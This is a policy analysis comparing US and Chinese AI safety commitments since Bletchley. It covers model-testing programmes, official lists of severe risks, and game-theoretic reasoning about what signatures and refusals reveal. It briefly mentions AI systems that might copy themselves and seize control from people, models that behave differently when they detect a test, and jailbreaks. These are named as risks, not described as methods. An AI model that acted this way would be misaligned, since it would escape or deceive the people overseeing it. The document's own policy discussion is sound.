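The governments at the Bletchley summit mandated the International AI Safety Report, a series that reviews the evidence on the capabilities, emerging risks and safety of general-purpose AI (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal, chairs it, and over 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Governments take part by nominating someone to an advisory panel. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the panel gave only technical feedback and does not endorse any policy.

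China nominated a member to the advisory panel for the 2026 International AI Safety Report, and the United States did not. IISD, a think tank on sustainable development, lists 28 countries with members on the panel. Twenty-six of them were at Bletchley, and the other two are Mexico and New Zealand. The only Bletchley countries missing are the United States and Britain, which commissioned the report. Yoshua Bengio, the report's chair, confirmed that the United States had backed the first edition and declined to back the second.

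The Trump administration does not seem to have published a reason. In the same month, it voted against appointing the members of the UN's scientific panel on AI, and Kratsios complained in New Delhi about "speculative risks". The UN panel has since produced its first report, which informed the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, according to Brookings (2026). China therefore backed both international assessments of AI in 2026, while the United States backed neither.

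China has kept to what it endorsed on this part of the Bletchley agenda, while the United States has stopped. Taking part demands little of China, since the panel only comments, and China gains standing by holding a seat while the United States stays away.

### American testing of frontier models

The United States has the stronger record on testing. Two days before the Bletchley summit, President Biden signed an executive order that called for "robust, reliable, repeatable, and standardized evaluations" of AI systems. The same week, his administration announced a US AI Safety Institute within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. According to NIST, the institute and its British counterpart also jointly tested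 a model that was not yet on sale.

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, including its testing and reporting requirements for developers, according to the law firm Linklaters. That June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from its name. He complained in the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

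But he kept the testing. CAISI was to sign voluntary agreements with developers and focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". He did not mention loss of control. CAISI would look for "covert, malicious behavior" only in the AI systems of America's adversaries. Its other new duties included assessing those systems and protecting American technology from foreign regulation.

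The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) traces today's US testing programme to the Biden administration. The programme has grown since. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. NIST did not name the models or publish results with the announcement, so outsiders cannot judge how demanding the tests were.

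Trump added a second layer on 2 June 2026 with an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It works in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations.
2. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
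3. Developers may give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before they plan to release them to other trusted partners.

All of this is voluntary, and the order bars using it to create a mandatory licence for new models. The benchmarks are classified, so the results will add little to any understanding shared with other countries.

The US government now comes close to playing the role in outside evaluation that governments accepted in the Seoul ministers' statement. Biden's officials endorsed the statement, but Trump's officials have done more to carry out this part of it, although they do not like the summits that produced it.

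### Chinese testing and the network of institutes

China's checks on AI products predate Bletchley. Since August 2023, it has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering the public generative AI services that could influence public opinion. The assessment largely covers the content a system produces, including political content, and would reveal little about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. The title of Carvao (2026), *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, presents China as the forerunner in reviewing models before release. That is fair on timing, but the two governments have mostly looked for different things.

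The nearest Chinese counterpart to the American and British institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which China announced around the time of the Paris summit. It has published nothing comparable to CAISI's count of evaluations. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization would replace the association as the country's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The British and American institutes could deal with the association as a fellow institute, but they could work through the new organisation only if their governments joined a Chinese-led body.

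The international network of safety institutes has developed without China. The US Commerce and State Departments hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024. There is no public record that China was invited, and it probably was not, so its absence is not a refusal. The network came out of the Seoul leaders' session, to which China was not invited, and China had no safety institute at the time.

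The United States can hardly claim that a network without China is the "internationally inclusive" one the Bletchley endorsers promised. That promise was about scientific research, so the International AI Safety Report arguably fulfils it better, but the United States no longer takes part in it. No official body on frontier AI risk now includes both states as willing members. CAISI's instruction to assess adversaries' systems makes an invitation to China even less likely.

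### What each government lists as a severe risk

China's main document is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, published the first version on 9 September 2024. The English text is in *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024) from SESEC, a European standards office in China. The committee listed cyberattacks among the abuses of AI. It also listed the danger that AI might one day copy itself, acquire outside resources and try to take control from people.

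The committee published the list less than four months after the Geneva talks, where Chinese officials had dismissed runaway AI as academic, according to Americans who were there. Such a list takes time to write, so some Chinese officials and experts were probably taking the idea seriously while their diplomats dismissed it. This supports Remler's suspicion that the delegation knew more than it admitted. China declined the REAIM Blueprint in Seoul the day after the list was published.

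The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework came out on 15 September 2025. Lin (2025), in the state newspaper article *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*, reports that the government drafted it with research organisations and leading companies. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, it includes technical recommendations for every stage of a system's life. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, find growing concern in the framework about loss of control over AI and the abuse of open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. The concern about open-source models is notable because Chinese companies publish many of the strongest ones.

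The drafters also added a principle on preventing loss of control, according to China Daily (2025). The newspaper cites a commentary by Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who wrote that the framework aims to protect "the long-term survival of humanity". Wang is a researcher and does not speak for the state, but China's internet regulator published the commentary on its website.

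Sheehan and Singer's article for the Carnegie Endowment (2025) quotes a warning in the framework about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" for nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The warning is about people learning to build weapons, not about AI systems that escape their operators or take part in launch decisions.

The American list is spread over several documents. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for evaluating frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for research on how to understand and control AI systems. The administration seldom publicizes these parts. The White House's fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), describes the plan only as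 a call to examine and remove onerous regulations. The only severe danger named in the order itself is cyberattack.

American wording has come closer to addressing loss of control since September 2026. On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of its models, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This last commitment covers one example of the control problems that governments had acknowledged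 at Bletchley.

In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. At its first meeting, the group agreed to address cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", and to commission a report on them from the president's science advisers, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. The word "accountability" suggests that the third topic could cover legal responsibility as much as runaway systems.

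| Severe risk | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Named in the Action Plan, CAISI's instructions and the accord | Named in Framework 2.0, along with nuclear weapons and missiles |
| Cyberattack | Named in all of the above, and the main subject of the June 2026 order | Named in the framework since 2024 |
| Loss of control | Accord: alignment and unintended hacking. Task force: "model control and accountability" | Named in the framework since 2024, and the subject of a principle in version 2.0 |
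| AI in nuclear decisions | Left to defence policy and the Lima statement | Left to the Lima statement |

The two countries' positions match well in the first two rows. Both governments worry about private groups and criminals using AI to build weapons or break into computers, and neither needed the other's encouragement. On loss of control, China's official wording has been more explicit, and the United States began to catch up only this autumn. This comparison covers the wording of documents, not the precautions each country takes. Geopolitechs describes the first framework as a "toolbox" rather than new hard law, and American testers had examined dozens of frontier models before the White House used the word "alignment" with the companies. Both countries handle the subject of the last row in another branch of policy, so a gap in civilian documents means little.

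*Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui et al., 2025) systematically compares more than 40 policy and corporate governance documents from the two countries, analysed in the original languages and sorted with an adapted version of the AGORA database's categories. It finds strong or moderate overlap in several areas, including concern about transparency and unreliable systems, which governments can share without believing in catastrophe. The study came out before the Action Plan and Framework 2.0, so it does not settle how far the two states' current lists agree. Its method is still useful because it is easy to find agreement by picking one striking sentence from each side.

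### How much of this Bletchley caused

The scientific report is the only part of this record that clearly resulted from the Bletchley summit. Most of the rest started earlier or has another explanation. Biden's order was ready before the summit opened, and his administration would very probably have created a safety institute without the summit.

According to SESEC, the committee wrote its first framework to implement China's own Global AI Governance Initiative. That initiative predates the Bletchley declaration and already covered testing and human control, so Beijing was endorsing in general terms a policy it already had.

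The American measures of 2026 look like reactions to the models. In *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring attributes the June order to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models and notes that the accord followed mounting calls for regulation. The administration had scorned the summits but ended up testing for much the same dangers the summits had discussed, which suggests that the evidence persuaded it more than any declaration did. I think there is about a one in ten chance that either government's list of severe risks would look much different if that government had stayed away from Bletchley.

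The United States has gone backwards on company transparency. Biden's reporting requirement was the nearest match to the Bletchley Declaration's sentence on transparency, and nothing has replaced it at the federal level. Under the accord, auditors report to a committee of each company's own board, and none of the accord's four layers of control involves publishing anything. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law as the technology develops.

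The task force could reverse some of this. It plans a system for AI companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model past its safeguards). Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the task force's charter raises the question of whether to make such warnings a legal duty, and that the task force's report is due within 120 days, which would be around the start of February 2027. Whether companies must give these warnings also matters for the planned incident channel with Beijing, since Washington cannot pass on news of an accident that a company has not disclosed.

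Bletchley has led to no direct joint action between the two states. They have not announced a joint test of any model or a shared testing method, and the exchange of testing practices that Bessent proposed in November would be the first such step.

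## What a signature or refusal can show about shared concern

American model testing and China's published list of severe risks are better evidence of concern than either government's endorsements, because officials had to commit money, time or political capital to them. Endorsing a declaration requires almost none of these. Economists and political scientists have studied how much an observer can learn from messages that take so little to send. Usually it is not much, though the answer depends on how far the two sides want the same thing.

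### What free words can reveal

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if sending it requires no sacrifice and commits the sender to nothing. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) set out the standard model. A sender who knows something the receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver then chooses an action that affects both. The receiver knows that the sender has its own interests and discounts the message accordingly.

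Unless the sender and receiver want exactly the same thing, the sender can credibly report only the range in which a fact falls. Suppose a government privately rates the danger of AI on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely. It would like its rival to act as if the danger were 0.1 higher, perhaps because it would gain if the rival slowed down. In the textbook version of the model, it can then send at most two believable messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". If it tried to be more precise, it would have a reason to exaggerate, and the rival would stop believing it. If the gap were 0.05 instead of 0.1, it could send three messages, and if the gap were 0.25 or more, the rival could learn nothing from its messages.

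According to *Cheap Talk* (2024), a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, talk can reveal everything when two sides have common interests and nothing when one side's gain is always the other's loss. The United States and China fall between these extremes, and where they fall depends on the subject. Neither gains if a terrorist group uses a model to make a pathogen, so a non-binding statement about that danger deserves some belief. A statement that the race itself is dangerous deserves less, because each country would gain if the other slowed its research.

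In May 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent addressed the easier subject of non-state actors. He told CNBC that a protocol with China would "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

### What a costly signal adds

An observer learns more from an act that a government would avoid if it were insincere. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two ways for leaders to send such a signal. They can sink costs, by paying at once for something like a troop mobilisation, or tie their hands, by making a public commitment that will hurt them at home if they abandon it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and on average they do better by tying their hands. He acknowledged that this logic does not seem to hold in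 every real crisis.

In *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, Yoder (2026) explains that a signal is credible if a dishonest sender would lose by sending it, even if an honest one loses nothing. A government that fears engineered pathogens loses little by testing its companies' models for that danger, since it wants the results anyway. A government that is only pretending to share this fear would waste money on the tests and annoy industry.

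By this definition, even a declaration can be a costly signal. Researchers at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, list four kinds of signal for AI. One is tying hands, which includes policy statements and votes in multilateral bodies, because a government that goes back on them may damage its reputation.

| Kind of signal | When the state pays | CSET's examples | Nearest case in the US–China record |
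|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its word | Policy statements, multilateral votes, pledges to test models | Summit texts, UN votes, the Lima statement |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules, testing facilities | American model testing, Chinese security assessments before launch |
| Installment costs | Later, over time | Lasting verification, accounting for chips in data centres | The incident channel, if the two governments open and staff it |
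| Reducible costs | At the start, but it can recover them | More interpretable models, work on standards | None that either has offered the other |

CSET is right in principle, but the penalty for breaking these particular promises looks tiny. The United States very probably voted for the UN resolution on military AI in 2024, opposed its successor in 2025, and does not seem to have suffered for it. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider whether Washington could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the United States seemed to benefit; Xi Jinping does not face competitive elections.

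Patell and Guest also describe two reasons why an honest signal can become unreliable over time. The first, which they call the type shift problem, is that a state's officials and their aims can change, although the usual models treat a state's character as fixed. Even if Biden's officials meant what they endorsed in Seoul, that would tell an observer little about Trump's officials. The second, the power shift problem, is that a state may behave differently once it is much stronger.

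Yoder makes a similar point about rising powers, which have good reasons to look cooperative while others can still constrain them. China is catching up fast in AI. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate that the best Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores in October, down from 15% earlier in the year. Endorsements China makes while it is catching up are therefore doubtful evidence of how Beijing would act with a lead. The same caution applies to American endorsements if the United States pulls far ahead.

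### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. An observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a state takes the dangers of AI seriously. A state that does would sign a declaration about those dangers 95% of the time, and one that doesn't would still sign 80% of the time, because signing has no downside and refusing looks bad.

Suppose half of 200 such states are concerned, and the declaration is signed by 95 concerned states and 80 unconcerned ones. Of the 175 signatories, 95 are concerned, or 54%. Seeing a state sign therefore raises an observer's estimate of the probability that it is concerned only from 50% to 54%.

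Suppose instead that the state lets foreign experts test its companies' newest models, and that 50% of concerned states and 5% of unconcerned ones would do this. Out of 100 states of each kind, 55 would allow testing and 50 of those would be concerned, so the observer's estimate that this state is concerned rises to 91%. The observer learns more from testing than from a signature because concerned states are 10 times as likely as unconcerned ones to allow testing, but only about 1.2 times as likely to sign. It would take 14 signatures, each given for independent reasons, to tell the observer as much as one decision to allow testing.

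Shared concern is harder to show than one state's concern, because both states have to be concerned. If the observer treats the two states' concern as independent, the chance that both are concerned starts at 25%. A signature from each state raises it to 29%, and an act that requires sacrifice from each raises it to 83%.

A refusal may reveal more than a signature about whether a state is concerned, provided the state refused because of what the text says about danger. On that assumption, if five concerned states and 20 unconcerned ones refuse, a refusal lowers the estimated chance that a state is concerned from 50% to 20%.

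Suppose the host adds a clause on another subject, such as a new UN body, and 90% of governments would refuse because of it, whatever they think of AI. Of the 100 concerned states, 90 refuse over the clause and 5% of the other ten refuse anyway, for an average of 90.5. Of the 100 unconcerned states, 92 refuse. A refusal therefore lowers the observer's estimate that a state is concerned only from 50% to 49.6%. If the clause explains every refusal, the estimate stays at 50%. The American refusal in Paris comes close to this case, since the statement contained almost nothing about severe risk. An observer who overlooked the other clauses would have become much more pessimistic about Washington without good reason.

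An observer often cannot tell which clause caused a refusal. Yoder lists this ambiguity among the main obstacles to reassurance, meaning attempts to convince a rival that one's goals are compatible with its own. A state with incompatible goals has an incentive to blame its uncooperative acts on issues that matter little to the other side, so even a stated reason for refusing is less conclusive than it seems.

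Acts that cost a country money can be ambiguous too. The American chip rule of November 2026 presumably costs American firms some business, and Bessent thinks it reduces danger. But a government that cared only about winning the AI race would have issued the same rule, so it is weak evidence of how much Washington fears AI. Fudan University's analysis calls chips the most readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity in their AI talks. If Washington relaxed the rule, Beijing would learn that the Americans want a deal, but not whether they are worried about AI.

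### Why governments that mean it still choose informal texts

The history of arms control suggests that two governments can be seriously worried about a danger without signing a treaty on it. Lipson (1991), in *Why are some international agreements informal?*, argues that states choose informal deals to avoid visible pledges and the politics of ratification, to move quickly and quietly, and to stay free to change their minds. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union used an informal deal to settle the Cuban missile crisis, which threatened nuclear war.

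SALT II, a treaty limiting American and Soviet strategic weapons, is a useful precedent for judging AI declarations. The two sides took seven years to negotiate it, and the US Senate never ratified it, but in 1981 the State Department announced that the United States would not undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. President Ronald Reagan kept criticising the treaty and accusing Moscow of breaking it, yet the United States stayed within its overall limits until late 1986. A short, non-binding statement thus held for years under a president who disliked the treaty. However, each side could count many of the other's weapons, whereas the United States and China have no such way to check each other's AI.

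Governments have further reasons to prefer non-binding agreements on AI. AI systems change faster than negotiators can draft treaties. Non-binding texts let governments that are unsure what they are regulating learn before they commit, keep control of their own policy, and settle for wording that partners with different aims can accept. It is also hard to imagine two-thirds of the US Senate approving an AI treaty with China. Concerned and unconcerned governments would therefore both have chosen non-binding texts, so that choice is almost no evidence against concern.

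The legal scholar Guzman finds it puzzling that states choose soft law, because international law has few means of enforcing any promise and soft law weakens the promise further. Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, distinguishes two ways an institution can influence states. It can commit a state to future behaviour, or it can signal what the state wants. The AI declarations commit their endorsers to almost nothing, so their value to an observer rests on the signal, which is weak for the reasons above.

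Informal deals can also include concessions in which a side gives up nothing it wanted to keep. As part of the Cuban missile crisis settlement, the United States removed its missiles from Turkey, which it may have been planning to do anyway. Lipson notes that clever negotiators can bargain away something they would have given up regardless, as long as the other side does not know it. MacCarthy and Schonander take a similar view of the Lima statement on nuclear launch decisions, but they think both sides gave up something they never wanted.

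### Three readings of the record

The most hopeful reading is that Washington and Beijing share a real fear of what AI could do. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute comes close to this view in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments from May 2026. He writes that the limited release of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, increased concern in both capitals about cyberattacks, biosecurity and loss of control.

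The best argument for this reading is that two governments with little trust in each other named several of the same dangers in their domestic documents, and that a US president who had dismissed talk of AI safety agreed to discuss it with China weeks after Mythos appeared. Fudan University quotes China's foreign ministry as confirming on 19 May that the presidents had agreed in Beijing to launch a government dialogue on AI. The agreement therefore dates from May, not from the September summit that later news reports credited. If the reading is right, we should expect both states to back texts that name severe dangers whoever the host is, to keep their positions when the president changes, and to cooperate more as models get stronger.

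Lizzi Lee, also of the Asia Society, gives a less comforting account in the same collection, in which China's concern only partly matches Washington's. Beijing at first suspected that Mythos was hype, or a pretext for restricting Chinese access. It then began to worry that American firms would keep such tools to themselves while Chinese telecoms, infrastructure and logistics remained exposed. On her account, Beijing fears American AI in particular. She adds that it also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead, and will probably speed up their development while it writes rules for them.

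A more sceptical reading is that states give up nothing by signing these texts. MacCarthy and Schonander argue this about Lima, and nobody prominent seems to argue it for the whole record, but the case for it is strong. The texts have no verification, their verbs are mild, and it is hard to name a policy that either government changed because of one. If this reading is right, we would expect both states to endorse almost any text that requires nothing of them and to refuse texts that bring meetings, reports or tests. We would also expect them to spend little effort on wording and to behave the same before and after they sign.

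James Andrew Lewis, a fellow at the Center for European Policy Analysis who has negotiated with China, shares some of this scepticism. At a Brookings event in October 2026, he said that arms control was not yet a suitable framework for AI because the two sides perceive the risks differently and lack the data needed to negotiate. He said that soft texts such as standards, principles and guidelines were more realistic.

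The remaining reading is that endorsements depend on the forum, who wrote the text and which government is in office. Jake Sullivan uses it to explain Beijing's reluctance before Lima. Fudan University applies it to the United States, noting that the AI talks begun in Geneva stalled once Trump took office. Both explanations call for some caution because each side is explaining the other's behaviour, but they fit known events. If they are right, positions should flip when a new government takes office or similar content moves to another forum, and each state should back its own texts more readily than its rival's.

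### How the readings fare against the record

The table covers fourteen of the fifteen main texts since 2023, sorted by date and then by content. It leaves out the Seoul leaders' declaration, which China had no chance to endorse. A few of the UN positions are inferences from partial voting lists, and the sorting by content is rough.

| Group of texts | Number | US backed | China backed | Both backed |
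|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to December 2024 | 9 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| Since January 2025 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Name mass-casualty weapons, nuclear use or loss of control | 6 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Name none of these | 8 | 7 | 7 | 6 |

The rows by date favour the reading based on governments. The United States backed all nine texts under Biden and two of the five under Trump, while China, under the same leader throughout, backed six of the nine and three of the five. If the three American refusals had fallen at random among the fourteen texts, all three would have been in the last five only about 3% of the time. But the two administrations considered different texts, so some of the difference may come from what the later hosts wrote.

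If shared concern alone determined what the two states signed, they should have jointly backed the texts that name the gravest dangers more often than the milder ones. The rows by content show the opposite, since both backed two of the six graver texts and six of the eight milder ones. Shared concern could still be present, because the graver texts also asked for more, such as outside testing or human control over whole weapons systems, and a government that takes a danger seriously may read a text about it more carefully. In that case, the two graver texts both states backed, Bletchley and Lima, are stronger evidence of shared concern than the six milder ones.

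The sceptical reading predicts refusals quite well. The Paris statement came with UN bodies, the 2025 military AI resolution with a meeting in Geneva, the Seoul ministers' statement with joint testing guidelines, and the A Coruña text with visits and shared information. The United States, China or both stayed out of each one. Both countries endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, whose signatories only took note of most of its projects.

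Governments evidently guard their wording, which weakens the sceptics' view that they care little about what they sign. Beijing did not accept the American sentence on nuclear launches in May 2024, which delayed agreement by six months, and in September 2026 it took care to avoid adopting the name "super intelligence". But governments are often protecting their status or a friendship, which has little to do with danger.

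The government in office explains signatures and refusals better than the forum or the drafter does. China co-sponsored the American-led UN resolution of 2024 and endorsed the texts that Britain and the Netherlands wrote, so it does not refuse Western drafts on principle. It gave different answers in Seoul and Lima, but the scope of the nuclear clause had changed too, so the forum may not be the only reason. The president alone cannot explain the American record, because Trump's officials refused the Paris text and endorsed the New Delhi one. An explanation based on the government in office can cover both decisions only if it includes the clauses about UN bodies, and it then overlaps with the sceptics' account.

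The two governments' domestic actions don't fit any of the readings neatly. Trump's officials have refused or opposed more of these texts than Biden's did, but they have also tested more models. Concern and signatures therefore seem almost unrelated, at least on the American side. Two of the readings could both be true, since governments can share some real fears and still choose which declarations to endorse for political reasons.

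The timing of the 2026 talks is weaker evidence of shared concern than Triolo suggests. Lee thinks Mythos at least partly drove the discussion of an AI protocol just before the May summit, which is plausible. But observers had expected Trump's visit for months, and both governments wanted to protect a trade truce, so they had a reason to announce some kind of dialogue at the summit even without Mythos.

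### Drafting for signatures, and too few cases

Hosts want signatures, so they draft texts that governments will sign. Officials circulate wording in advance, find out what each government will refuse, and take it out. If a host does this perfectly, concerned and unconcerned states both sign 100% of the time, and a signature in the invented example would not change the observer's estimate of a state's concern. The informative part is the wording left after editing. "Catastrophic" stayed in the Bletchley text and "risk" did not make it into the New Delhi text, but outsiders rarely know who asked for a word or who struck it out.

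Selection also affects refusals. The sponsor of a UN resolution needs only a majority, so Mexico could demand human control over nuclear command systems knowing that the nuclear powers would vote no or abstain. Agreements that governments keep quiet are missing from the record, and Lipson's argument implies that these could include some of the more serious ones.

The cases are also few. Only two civilian declarations, Bletchley and the Seoul ministers' statement, focus on severe risks from frontier AI, and China endorsed the first and declined the second. Only two American administrations and one Chinese leader have made the choices. The texts are not independent either, because drafters copy wording that governments have already accepted. With so few cases, an explanation with three factors (forum, authors and government) can fit nearly any pattern after the fact. Its good score in the table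 is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if someone had published the predictions in 2023.

### Whether the two states mean the same thing

Two governments can endorse the same sentence and mean different things by it. In 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Basic Principles Agreement, which was supposed to set rules for their rivalry. Lipson notes that the agreement gave the false impression that the United States accepted the Soviet view of peaceful coexistence and of competition in other regions. The political scientist Alexander George called such elements a "pseudoagreement".

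This could easily happen again with "safety". The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". Xinhua's English account of the Shenzhen meeting has Xi speaking of guarding against "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as writing "security risks" for what is evidently the same remark. Both governments could therefore sincerely endorse "safe AI" and still test for different things, such as dangerous capabilities in Washington and political content in Beijing.

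The published terms of the AI dialogue have the same weakness. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two September texts together, and they are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The close wording is good evidence that the two sides negotiated the text, but the text doesn't name any danger. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences on AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

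"Human control" is ambiguous even when both sides apply it to AI as a whole. In his New York speech, Bessent spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", as quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). This sounds close to Xi's phrase, but in a one-party state, human control could easily mean control by the authorities, which many Americans would count among the dangers.

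Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or escalate a war. Until officials have worked through some together, they may not know whether they disagree. At the Brookings event, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment made a similar suggestion about civilian AI, proposing technical exchanges on how to evaluate loss of control and how to test models that behave differently when they detect a test. Engineers comparing such tests would soon learn whether both sides are measuring the same thing.
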